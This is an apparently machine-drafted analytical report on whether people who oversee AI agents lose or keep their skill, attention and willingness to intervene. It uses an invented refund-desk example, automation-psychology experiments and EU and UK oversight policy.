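# Whether human oversight capacity persists once AI systems or leaders resume control

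## What oversight capacity consists of, and what happens when control changes hands

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises the system and can step in when it goes wrong. This practice is older than artificial intelligence. Pilots supervise autopilots, and control-room operators watch plants that mostly run themselves. Oversight now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, while people check some of what they do. A company that uses an agent for customer service usually keeps a few people to watch it. It relies on them to notice and reverse mistakes, and to do the work themselves if the agent fails completely.

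It is an open question whether human overseers can still do their job after a year of watching an AI system, and how their ability changes once they have stepped in, run things for a while and handed the work back. Organizations faced something similar long before AI, whenever a chief executive fell ill, a deputy ran the firm and the chief returned. Evidence about leaders is therefore also relevant, but less directly, because checking the leader is not normally a subordinate's job.

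Oversight capacity, in what follows, is the ability of the people responsible for a system to notice that it is going wrong, judge what to do, and overrule or replace it in time. An invented example will help to take it apart. Eight clerks at an online shop decide refund requests. Most are easy. Some are not: a customer reports a missing parcel, the courier's record shows a delivery, and the same customer made the same claim twice last year. The shop then brings in an AI agent that reads the requests, looks up the orders and pays or refuses, and the clerks move to watching it. Their oversight capacity has five parts:

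- Skill at the task. A clerk can take the missing-parcel claim and reach a sound decision without the agent.
- Current knowledge of the situation. The clerk knows this month's returns policy, which courier is having a bad week, and how the agent has been treating such claims lately.
- Attention to the system. The clerk actually reads the agent's decisions, closely enough for a wrong one to stand out.
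- Willingness to overrule it. Having seen a wrong decision, the clerk reverses it, even though the agent is usually right and the reversal may need explaining to a manager.
- Authority and time to act. The software allows the reversal, the manager backs it, and the money has not yet left.

The parts depend on one another (a skilled clerk needs less time, for instance), but a serious gap in just one can let a bad refund through.

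### How this compares with a published account

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects; a stop button that does nothing is only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and about which action would avert it. Self-control means being able to choose that action and follow through. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On the paper's account, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

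Most of the five parts have a rough counterpart there. Knowledge of the situation corresponds to epistemic access, and authority to causal power. Attention falls under self-control, which can fail when a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull to watch that a normal person's mind wanders. Willingness corresponds largely to fitting intentions, which can fail when people must file a report after each override. If they doubt they could justify an override, they may let a wrong output stand. Time appears instead as a pressure that undermines the conditions. Someone with a few seconds to answer a warning may not understand it, and an option to override that lasts a split second may not count as one.

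The main difference is skill. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition because being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their conditions already cover. This seems right for defining effective oversight at a given moment, but it is less useful for asking what lasts. Two clerks might both misjudge the missing-parcel claim, one because she hasn't read the new returns policy, which would take half an hour, and the other because he hasn't decided a disputed claim for a year and has lost the skill. Both lack epistemic access, but they need different remedies, and there is no reason to expect the two problems to develop at the same speed. Skill also matters more when the agent stops completely, because the clerks then have no output to overrule and must handle customers' claims themselves.

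Authority may affect more than the power to act. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. People can feel less knowledgeable without knowing less, but a clerk whose only button reads "approve" could plausibly stop keeping up with the returns policy. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a related connection in job design, matching opportunities for mastery with epistemic access, and stimulating work and autonomy with self-control. This match is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how long anyone's ability lasts.

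It is also unclear whether humans have this capacity to begin with. Critics of human oversight, as Sterz and colleagues summarize them, point out that people accept wrong outputs from machines and also override correct ones. The evidence is mixed, since operators in other studies did catch the machine's errors. The critics also find it ironic that companies often buy such systems to get around human imperfection and then appoint the same imperfect humans to supervise them. Any claim that oversight capacity persists or fades needs a baseline.

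### The control sequence and its three measures

The refund team goes through four stages:

1. The clerks decide refunds themselves.
2. The agent decides refunds and the clerks monitor it.
3. The agent's supplier has an outage, and the clerks take the work back. The moment they start is the takeover.
4. The supplier restores the service and the agent resumes, which is the return of control. The clerks go back to monitoring.

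When a leader holds control, the interim period corresponds to the outage, and control returns when the leader does.

Suppose the shop tests its clerks with 50 old requests, 20 of which they should refuse, and counts how many of the 20 they catch. The scores below are made up.

| When the clerks take the test | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Before the agent starts (A₀) | 18 |
| Nine months later, on the first morning of the outage (A₁) | 12 |
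| Ten days later, at the end of the outage (A₂) | 16 |
| Three months after the agent resumes (A₃) | 13 |

The loss while the agent works is A₀ − A₁, or 6 points. Readiness at takeover depends on how A₁ compares with what the job requires. If the shop needs only 12, its clerks are ready despite the loss, but if it needs 15, they are not. The difference between loss and readiness is clearest for new staff, because a clerk who joined after the agent started has lost nothing but may not be ready at all.

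Carry-over is the share of the ability gained or refreshed during the outage that remains after the return of control:

(A₃ − A₁) / (A₂ − A₁) = (13 − 12) / (16 − 12) = 1/4

That fraction may understate the outage's effect. Without the outage, the clerks might have fallen from 12 to 10 by the date of the last test, in which case the ten days of practice were still adding three points rather than one. To find out, the shop would need to test a similar team that never had the outage. It would also have to account for the effect of the test itself, since deciding 50 old requests is practice.

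No known study follows overseers of AI agents through all four stages, but research on related cases covers parts of the sequence. Tests of pilots who have spent years with autopilots are relevant to loss, trials that take AI help away are relevant to readiness, and experiments that pass a task back and forth come closest to testing carry-over. Applying these findings to the refund team requires an inference, which is weaker when the people studied never had to supervise anything.

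### Doing the work and watching it

The test in the table measures how well the clerks decide refunds. How well they watch the agent is a separate matter.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refund decisions a day and gets five wrong. A clerk who reworked every case might catch all five, but would then be doing the agent's job. A clerk who monitors the agent has to sample, skim and look for patterns. That requires staying alert through 995 correct decisions and knowing how this particular agent tends to fail, which may differ from how a tired human fails. Someone excellent at deciding refunds can be bad at monitoring. Conversely, a fraud analyst who has never decided a refund could notice that payouts to one postcode had tripled overnight and stop the agent within a minute, but then not know how to decide the cases left in the queue.

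The two abilities do strengthen each other. Sterz and colleagues note that physicians with substantial expertise in a disease may be better able to recognize when a system has misdiagnosed it. They list training as a separate aid, citing research in which showing people a system's errors helped them spot such errors later. The refund team seems to need both abilities, and training in one will not automatically provide the other.

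An outage is also an easy test in one respect, because everybody knows that the agent has stopped. The clerks do not have to notice a fault or be willing to contradict the agent. If they cope well, that is good evidence of their skill, knowledge and authority, but little evidence of their attention or willingness. An agent that quietly pays fraudulent claims for a week would test both.

### What laws and companies require

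Agents already do a great deal of the work within AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026 that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same letter that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. This figure compares the value of usage with pay, so it doesn't show what share of tasks agents completed or how much of their output anyone checked, but it suggests that there is far more to check than there used to be.

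The most detailed legal list of what overseers should be capable of is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues quote, providers must enable the overseers to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
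- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26(2) adds that overseers need the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover knowledge and authority well. They address attention with a reminder about bias, and skill only through the word "competence". They hardly address willingness, and Sterz and colleagues observe that the law has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions. None of the five abilities is the ability to do the work once the system has halted, which the refund clerks would need during an outage. Neither article sets an interval for checking that overseers still have these abilities, whereas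 regular practice is compulsory in aviation and nuclear power.

These duties do not apply yet. They were to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to safety law. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary from the proposal stage, lists Article 14 among the affected obligations. An agent that handles ordinary refunds would probably fall outside both annexes anyway, so the shop would decide for itself what its clerks should be able to do.

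In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, with the overriding objective that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) lists rules that the AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Such rules protect overseers' authority and help keep them informed, but a model that accepts every correction is still of limited use to an overseer who no longer sees what needs correcting.

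On November 30, 2026, Burnham told the committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems and that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The first of its four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This goal is close to the definition of oversight capacity above. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

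### Complacency, deskilling, learned dependence and role reversion

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. If the refund agent goes wrong once in ten thousand cases, an occasional spot check may be enough, and Sterz and colleagues accept that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably. But they warn that a long spell without bad consequences breeds what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

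Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use, called skill decay, or the failure to learn it at all, because a machine does the task. It includes both the clerk who has lost the skill of handling disputed claims and the new colleague who never learned it.

People have learned dependence when an arrangement has taught them to rely on a leader or a machine for things they could do themselves. A dependent clerk might still score 18 out of 20 on the test but wait for the agent to decide at work, so a test of skill alone would miss the dependence.

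Role reversion is going back to a subordinate or monitoring role after a period of being in charge. The term refers only to the change of role, which does not necessarily weaken oversight. Clerks who have run refunds for ten days may keep questioning the agent's decisions for months after it resumes the work, or they may be skimming them again by the end of the week.

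## Why ability fades or survives when someone else does the work

In the early 1980s, control systems ran many industrial plants while operators stood by to take over when something abnormal happened. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement undermines itself because it gives operators a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process by hand.

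### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. At the refund desk, those would be the disputed parcels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same division of work with AI agents, where the agents take over simple routine work and people step in only for complex edge cases and critical failures.

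Operators then lose the practice that those hard cases require. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people don't use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor replacement for practice because this knowledge develops through use and feedback.

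Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) raises the same concern about AI: today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who built their judgment before AI, while firms hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average. Readiness can therefore be poor even after a modest loss of skill. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks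 have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, because automation helps while it works, but a higher degree of it makes failures worse.

Watching the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, it is unclear how a person should judge which of those decisions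 to accept.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and from examples in plants and cockpits, so it does not measure how much ability anyone loses. Some of the argument transfers poorly to refund clerks, who have no delicate controls to adjust and always have something to read. The points about unused knowledge and stale information seem to transfer well. They suggest that the loss grows with time away from the work and that readiness is worst in the first hour, before the clerks have caught up. Bainbridge proposed no rate for carry-over, the third measure, but did suggest a short period of hands-on control in every shift, which would make most sense if the benefit of practice fades quickly.

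### The retention curve and relearning

A simple way to put a rate on the loss is the retention curve:

R(t) = F + (1 − F)e^(−t/τ)

R is the share of the original skill that remains after a time t without practice. F is the floor, the share that never disappears. The constant τ (tau) is the time it takes to lose about 63% of the skill above the floor.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso et al., 2026) uses this form of decay in a model of people who choose between working alone and using AI. In the model, an AI user's skill falls at a rate proportional to its distance from the floor. Solving that equation for someone who starts fully skilled gives the curve above.

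Suppose, using invented values, that F = 0.4 and τ = 12 months. After six months, a clerk who only monitors the agent has 0.4 + 0.6e^(−0.5), or about 0.76, of the original skill. To keep everyone from dropping below 0.8, the shop has to run a refresher drill after 12 × ln(1.5) months, or about 4.9. If the drill fully restores the skill, the next one is due 4.9 months later. A drill that restores only half of the lost skill would bring the clerk back to 0.9, and the next one would be due after 2.7 months.

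These intervals depend heavily on τ. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier work that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills, and the illustration uses a half-life of 8.3 months. With a half-life of one month, the shop would need a full drill roughly every 18 days. Measured decay rates vary widely between skills, so the shop could not safely use a rate measured for another job.

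The curve also predicts carry-over. Suppose that clerks who once scored 18 out of 20 monitor the agent for nine months, regain everything in a short outage, and then monitor for three more months. With the same F and τ, they score 12.3 just before the outage, 18 at the end of it and 15.6 three months later. Carry-over is (15.6 − 12.3) / (18 − 12.3), or 58%. A similar team without an outage would be down to 11.2 by then. On this theory, a spell of manual work always helps, but the benefit always fades. The gap between the two teams shrinks by the factor e^(−t/τ), whatever the floor, so 78% of it remains after three months and 37% after a year.

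The calculations so far assume that drills leave τ unchanged. If each drill instead multiplied τ by, say, 1.5, slowing later decay, the gaps between drills would grow from 4.9 months to 7.3, 10.9 and 16.4. The shop would need three drills in the first three years instead of seven. Carry-over would improve with each takeover, and a study of a single outage would underestimate what a regular programme could achieve.

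#### Savings

People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, even if they seem to have forgotten it. Psychologists call this savings and measure it as the share of the original learning time that the person no longer needs. If a clerk first took 20 days to become good at handling disputed claims and later takes five days to get back to that level, savings are (20 − 5)/20, or 75%. Savings can be this high even if the clerk did no better than a beginner on the first morning back.

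Savings, the faster relearning of a skill one once had, make a large difference to how much ability people regain when they take over. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, skill returns at the same rate at which it fades. With τ = 12 months, ten days of practice during an outage would recover less than 3% of the lost skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) also uses one rate for learning and forgetting, and reports that its qualitative results hold if the rates differ. Using a single rate is reasonable for long-run outcomes, but during an outage, fast relearning may determine whether a team becomes competent before the outage ends.

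*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of an existing skill as the easiest of three training harms to remedy in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. Savings, meaning that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, would make that remedy quick. Savings would not help a clerk who joined after the agent started, because that clerk has nothing to relearn.

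#### How well the curve is supported

There is little evidence for this exact shape. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits one model of dependence on AI and other tools to declines in four domains, including exam performance and the spatial memory of people who use GPS. Only the decay rate and the timescale vary between domains. Each fit uses a single time point, which leaves zero degrees of freedom, as the paper acknowledges. A curve with one adjustable number can pass through any single measurement, so the fits can't distinguish exponential decay from a straight line.

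A single score for skill may also be too coarse. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which people learn much less from a task when they use AI, and repeated reliance can slowly erode what they know. The hypothesis is that routine performance stays acceptable while the ability to adapt weakens. These assumptions are built into the simulation and were not tested on people. But if they are right, the clerks could pass a test made of old refund requests and fail only when a new kind of fraud appeared.

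### Learning not to respond

A clerk who could easily spot a wrong refund may still fail to look at it, and skill decay doesn't explain why. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) studied this problem in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, using a network of simple linked units in which experience changes the strength of the links.

The central idea is that people also learn to do nothing. When a clerk decides refunds by hand, each suspicious claim requires a response, and responding strengthens the link between the two. After the agent takes over, similar claims keep arriving, but the clerk no longer needs to act and gradually learns not to. This new habit competes with the old one when the agent misses something. A period of manual work partly undoes the new habit because suspicious claims require action again.

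The model reproduces several laboratory findings, including the decline in monitoring, the effects of task complexity and varying reliability, and the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator. This counts in its favor because one account covers results that researchers had previously described with little theory. We can't tell from the model how fast the habit would form or fade over months at a refund desk.

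If the mechanism does apply there, what happened during the months of monitoring matters as well as how long they lasted. Clerks monitoring an agent with no visible errors constantly practice not intervening, while clerks whose agent makes a visible error every week have reasons to keep looking. Their scores on an announced test might hardly change. After an outage, the clerks would start learning not to respond again as soon as the agent resumed. Carry-over from an outage could therefore be short for attention and long for skill, even in the same person.

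In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose a rival explanation, that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to match a lighter workload. A clerk with little to do would have less attention available when trouble starts, regardless of habits. If capacity expands again with the workload, a period of manual work would help while it lasted but might have little effect afterward. Other demanding work done alongside the monitoring could then protect attention just as well as deciding refunds. It would be hard to explain such protection by a link between suspicious claims and responses.

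### Dependence without lost skill

Learned dependence comes from people's expectations and low confidence. After the agent has settled every claim for months, a clerk expects it to settle the next one too, or expects to get in trouble with the manager for interfering. The clerk may also doubt their own judgment after watching the agent outperform colleagues. Staff can come to depend on a chief executive in a similar way, unless a substitute for leadership, such as thorough professional training, makes the chief's guidance unnecessary.

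Bainbridge linked operators' confidence to their skill, because skilled operators know they can take over. But willingness to take control can change much faster than skill. Bainbridge quotes an earlier report by Sinaiko that people let a computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Their skill would not have changed with the workload. At one automated plant, managers had to stay for the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

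Expectations can also change as soon as people learn that the agent is down, because they can no longer wait for it. Dependent clerks may therefore be more ready to take over than their months of deference suggest. The effect on their behavior after the agent returns should depend on how the outage went. Clerks who handled it well may trust themselves more and challenge the agent more often. If they paid a string of fraudulent claims and everyone was relieved to have the agent back, they may defer more than they did before. The retention curve cannot account for this increase in deference, because practice in the curve never leaves anyone worse off.

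Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model skill and reliance as separate quantities that affect each other. Skill is θ, the fraction of tasks that a person delegates is p, and the AI's own skill is θₐ. The constant Δ sets the strength of skill decay and κ the speed at which reliance adapts:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

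People become more skilled with practice and less skilled when they delegate. They rely more on an AI whenever they expect it to do better than they would, so correctly judging that it is better can make them dependent on it.

If somebody else fixes p, the share of work delegated, skill settles at one level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With half the work delegated and Δ = 2, that level is one third. If people adjust p themselves, the model has two stable outcomes, either full skill with no delegation or minimal skill with full delegation. The outcome a person reaches depends on where they start, and a more capable AI makes more starting points lead to minimal skill.

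In this model, if the shop decides how much the agent does, the clerks drift back to the same skill level after every outage. If each clerk decides, an outage could raise a clerk's skill just enough to cross the boundary, and the benefit would then grow after the agent resumed. A slightly shorter outage might have no lasting effect. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to be qualitative and did not calibrate it to human behavior, so it gives no reason to expect the boundary at any particular point, but it is a reason to look at individual clerks as well as the team's average.

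Frigerio and colleagues find a similar trap for whole populations, in which people copy whichever way of working seems more beneficial. In their example, working alone at full skill is worth 1. AI use jumps to a high level once AI's basic benefit reaches about 0.925, and drops back only when that benefit falls to about 0.325. While AI use is high, many people lose the skill that made working alone attractive, so they keep using AI even if it becomes moderately worse.

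Their model also shows how two teams with the same average skill can differ. Suppose skill can't fall below 0.4, and two of eight clerks work by hand at any time. If the same two always do it, they stay at 1.0 and the other six sink to 0.4. If all eight rotate quickly, each ends up near 0.55. The average is 0.55 either way. Two experts may well be better at catching a subtle fraud, but only if one of them is on shift. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) calls this kind of long-run split "skill polarization" and assumes that users consider only their short-term interests. But in Caosun and Aral's model, even a decision-maker who fully foresees the skill loss may still choose AI, because the gains come early.

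### The case for delegating

Losing a skill may not always mean losing the capacity to oversee. Clerks who no longer process hundreds of easy refunds have time to look for patterns, question the returns policy and learn how this agent fails. They might score worse on old requests but be better overseers. Bainbridge's own paper contains some support for this. Pilots in a study by Johannsen and Rouse reported less planning under autopilot in abnormal environmental conditions, but more in aircraft emergencies, where the autopilot seems to have freed them to think. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better for a single simple loop, while an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator.

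Well-learned skills may also last, and the retention curve allows for this. If F is 0.8 or more, a clerk never falls below the shop's threshold and needs no drill. If F is 0.4 but τ is five years, one drill every two years is enough.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. In Caosun and Aral's equations, a worker can lose skill and still produce more. Suppose a fully skilled person working alone produces 1, and AI benefits experts and novices equally. With the parameter values from one of the paper's illustrations and an AI contribution of 1.5 on the same scale, a far-sighted decision-maker settles on using AI for 37.5% of the work. The worker's unaided skill drops to 0.625, but output with AI settles at about 1.05. With an AI contribution of 1, output settles at about 0.98, so the same kind of use leaves the worker slightly less productive in the long run.

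Even in the favorable case, a worker who produces 1.05 with the AI produces only 0.625 if it fails. Higher output with the AI is therefore not evidence that the worker is ready to work without it.

How much this matters depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can keep workers actively involved in AI-assisted work by giving up some current output. Involvement can be most valuable when the AI is moderately reliable, because workers have nothing to stay ready for if it never fails, and an AI that often fails is barely worth using. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. These positions are compatible because rarer failures give operators less natural practice, which makes readiness more expensive to maintain,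 and also give the firm fewer occasions to profit from it. A firm may sensibly let its refund skills fade. But it may also let skills fade when their loss would mainly hurt other people, and its own calculation is a poor guide in those cases.

The claim about higher-level judgment is harder to assess. In *The "U-shaped curve" of cognitive offloading to AI tools*, Belshaw relays an account of the recent debate in education. Favero and colleagues warned in 2025 that offloading mental work harms learning unless people redirect the freed effort to other meaningful tasks. Lodge and Loble argued in March 2026 that offloading isn't inherently harmful. On either view, the refund clerks benefit only if they use the freed time for something demanding, and a shop that cuts the team from eight to three leaves no freed time for that.

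Caosun and Aral also point out that people develop expertise through the very work that AI takes over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes a similar point about narrow, repetitive tasks, and proposes that delegation systems give junior staff work at the edge of their ability and gradually withdraw the AI's support. The case for delegation therefore looks strongest for veterans whose skills are already established. It is also stronger for work that can wait, such as refunds a shop can hold for a day while its clerks get used to the task, than for work that can't, such as flying an aircraft. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down.

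### Observations that would separate the explanations

All of these processes could affect the same team at once, so a fall in one overall score would not reveal the cause. To find it, the refund shop would need to vary the test and watch what the clerks do. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation if it were the only one that applied.

| Observation | Lost skill | Learned non-response | Learned dependence | Delegation improves judgment |
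|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide old requests in an announced test | Scores fall | Scores hold | Scores hold | Scores may fall |
| The agent makes unannounced errors in its normal work | Clerks read the cases but misjudge them | Clerks don't open the cases | Clerks see the errors but let them stand | Clerks catch more than before |
| An outage begins | Recovery takes days, though less time than new staff need | Attention returns as cases demand action | Clerks act once they know the agent is off | Clerks are slow on routine cases but good at setting priorities |
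| The agent resumes after a badly handled outage | Some refreshed skill remains | Clerks stay alert for a while | Clerks defer more than before | Clerks apply what they learned to their checks |

Recording which cases the clerks opened would help distinguish misjudgment from inattention, and having them privately note their opinion before they see the agent's decision would show whether they depend on it. Planting errors in the agent's output is riskier. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it, so planting too many errors would change the behavior being measured.

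Showing how carry-over changes over time requires testing the clerks several times after the agent resumes, for example at one week, one month, three months and a year, and comparing them with a similar team that had no outage. A steadily shrinking gap between the teams would fit the retention curve. If some clerks kept improving while others fell back to where they had started, that would favor Huang and Vishnoi's model, especially if it happened only where clerks could choose how much to delegate.

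## Laboratory experiments in which control passes back and forth

Psychologists have compared people who get a spell of manual work with people who don't, though over minutes rather than months. The most direct tests of carry-over come from a group at the Catholic University of America in the early 1990s. The researchers had people watch an automated task, gave the task back to some of them for ten minutes, and then let the machine resume. They counted how many of the machine's failures people caught before and after. They called the method adaptive task allocation, which means handing a task back and forth between person and machine, either on a schedule or according to performance.

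### Ten minutes of manual work

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave participants a simulated flight. Participants had to keep a drifting marker on target and manage fuel by hand while software watched the engine for malfunctions. The software sometimes missed malfunctions, and participants had to catch them. A refund clerk who answers customers' emails while monitoring the agent is in a similar position.

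Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the software resumed control. In another group, participants took over only if they had detected too few of the software's failures to meet a set standard. The control group never took over. For the first 40 minutes, all groups detected the software's failures poorly. Once the software was running the task again, both takeover groups detected significantly more of them.

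*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy progress report, includes two conference papers by the same research group that give detection rates for an experiment of this design. The rates may differ from those in the 1996 article. Eighteen people without pilot training took part, six per group if the groups were equal. The researchers divided the time into ten-minute blocks.

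| Block | Groups with a manual spell | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4: software runs the engine task | about 35% of failures detected | about 35% |
| 5 | participants do the task by hand | software continues |
| 6: software runs the task for everyone | about 60% | about 30% |

The lead then shrank over the remaining blocks. One of the papers also reports an overall benefit of "about 62%", but this could be a detection rate or a relative improvement, so the block 6 figures are easier to interpret.

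An earlier experiment in the same series shows how much ability to detect malfunctions people lost under automation, and so how much there was to recover. Non-pilots caught over 75% of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand but only about 32% when they were backing up the software. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70% to 55%.

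If the manual spell lifted people to that 75%, carry-over in the first ten minutes was (60 − 35) / (75 − 35), or about 63%. This figure is rough because the 75% comes from different people and doing the task by hand differs from catching the software's misses. The comparison with the control group is more reliable and gives a lead of 30 percentage points. But with six people in a group, a single participant who goes from 30% to 90% raises the average by ten points. The researchers found further support when they repeated the experiment with pilots. The two groups performed equally well before the manual spell, and the group that had it did significantly better afterward.

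### Takeovers by schedule and by performance

Everyone in the scheduled group took over when the researchers expected monitoring to be poor. Under the other rule, people took over only if they had detected less than 57% of failures. A shop could likewise have every clerk decide refunds by hand one morning a month, or require this only of clerks who had recently missed too many of the agent's errors.

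A schedule is simpler because it needs no measurement, but it also takes up the time of clerks who are already paying attention. The performance rule avoids this, but only if the shop knows which of the agent's decisions were wrong. The laboratory researchers had programmed the failures, so they could score everyone exactly. A shop would have to plant errors or wait for complaints.

Both rules produced about the same benefit. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because detection averaged only 35% beforehand, so most people under the performance rule probably fell below 57% and had the takeover anyway. Morrison includes a follow-up experiment in which some participants who fell below the standard could refuse the takeover. The first results again showed a benefit lasting several blocks, and no rule had a clear advantage.

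### What the manual spell changed

Participants almost certainly lost and regained attention, since 40 minutes is unlikely to be long enough to forget how to recognize an engine malfunction. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about skill decay. Their results fit the idea that people unlearn and relearn a habit of responding. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates this process with a network.

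Other explanations also fit. People who do the task by hand may learn how often the engine malfunctions and stop assuming that the software handles every malfunction. They might also infer from the takeover that the experimenters care about the engine task, especially since a warning came before the software resumed. Or any change of activity might have refreshed people who had been doing the same thing for 40 minutes. The control group had no break, no announcement and no different task, so the experiment shows that the combination worked but not which part was responsible.

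This affects how much the shop has to change its work to fix the problem. If information is enough, the shop can show its clerks a list of the agent's errors from last week. If a change of activity is enough, the clerks can spend an hour on something else. The shop has to stop the agent, or at least withhold some cases from it, only if the clerks need to handle cases themselves.

### Attempts to repeat and extend the result

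In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), including Mouloua, who co-wrote the 1996 article, tested a spell of manual control again with 60 participants. Four groups used either the original flight software or a newer version, on a cathode-ray or flat screen, and took over the monitoring task halfway through. A fifth group never took over. The manual spell had no significant effect on detection, but the software version had a significant effect.

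A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect. But if a period of manual control doubles detection, the difference should usually show up even in groups of 12 to 15 people, unless individuals differ enormously. The original 30-point lead was probably either an overestimate or dependent on task details that the later team changed, and in either case a shop shouldn't plan on detection doubling.

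Because the benefit fades, repeated takeovers might be needed to sustain it. In another of the experiments in Morrison, non-pilots took over in block 5 and again in block 8 of twelve. Their detection was significantly better in the periods after the takeovers than before the first one. The researchers concluded that higher levels of performance need more frequent takeovers, so one could choose the interval to suit the level required. Continuing the pattern in this experiment, with 20 minutes of automation between spells of manual work, would be expensive because clerks would do the agent's job for a third of the day. None of these experiments tested intervals of days or weeks, which are the ones a shop could afford.

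Timing may matter too. The same laboratory later had 24 pilots fly a simulator for an hour, with a quiet phase between two busy ones. Pilots who took over the engine display in the quiet phase caught more failures in the last 20 minutes, after the software had resumed. Pilots who had to take it over in the busy phases did no better than pilots who never took over. The quiet-phase group also got automated help with steering in the last phase, which could explain part of its advantage. Still, an outage at the refund desk would be more like a busy phase, because all the agent's work lands on the clerks at once, so a drill at a quiet time might refresh their attention even if an outage would not.

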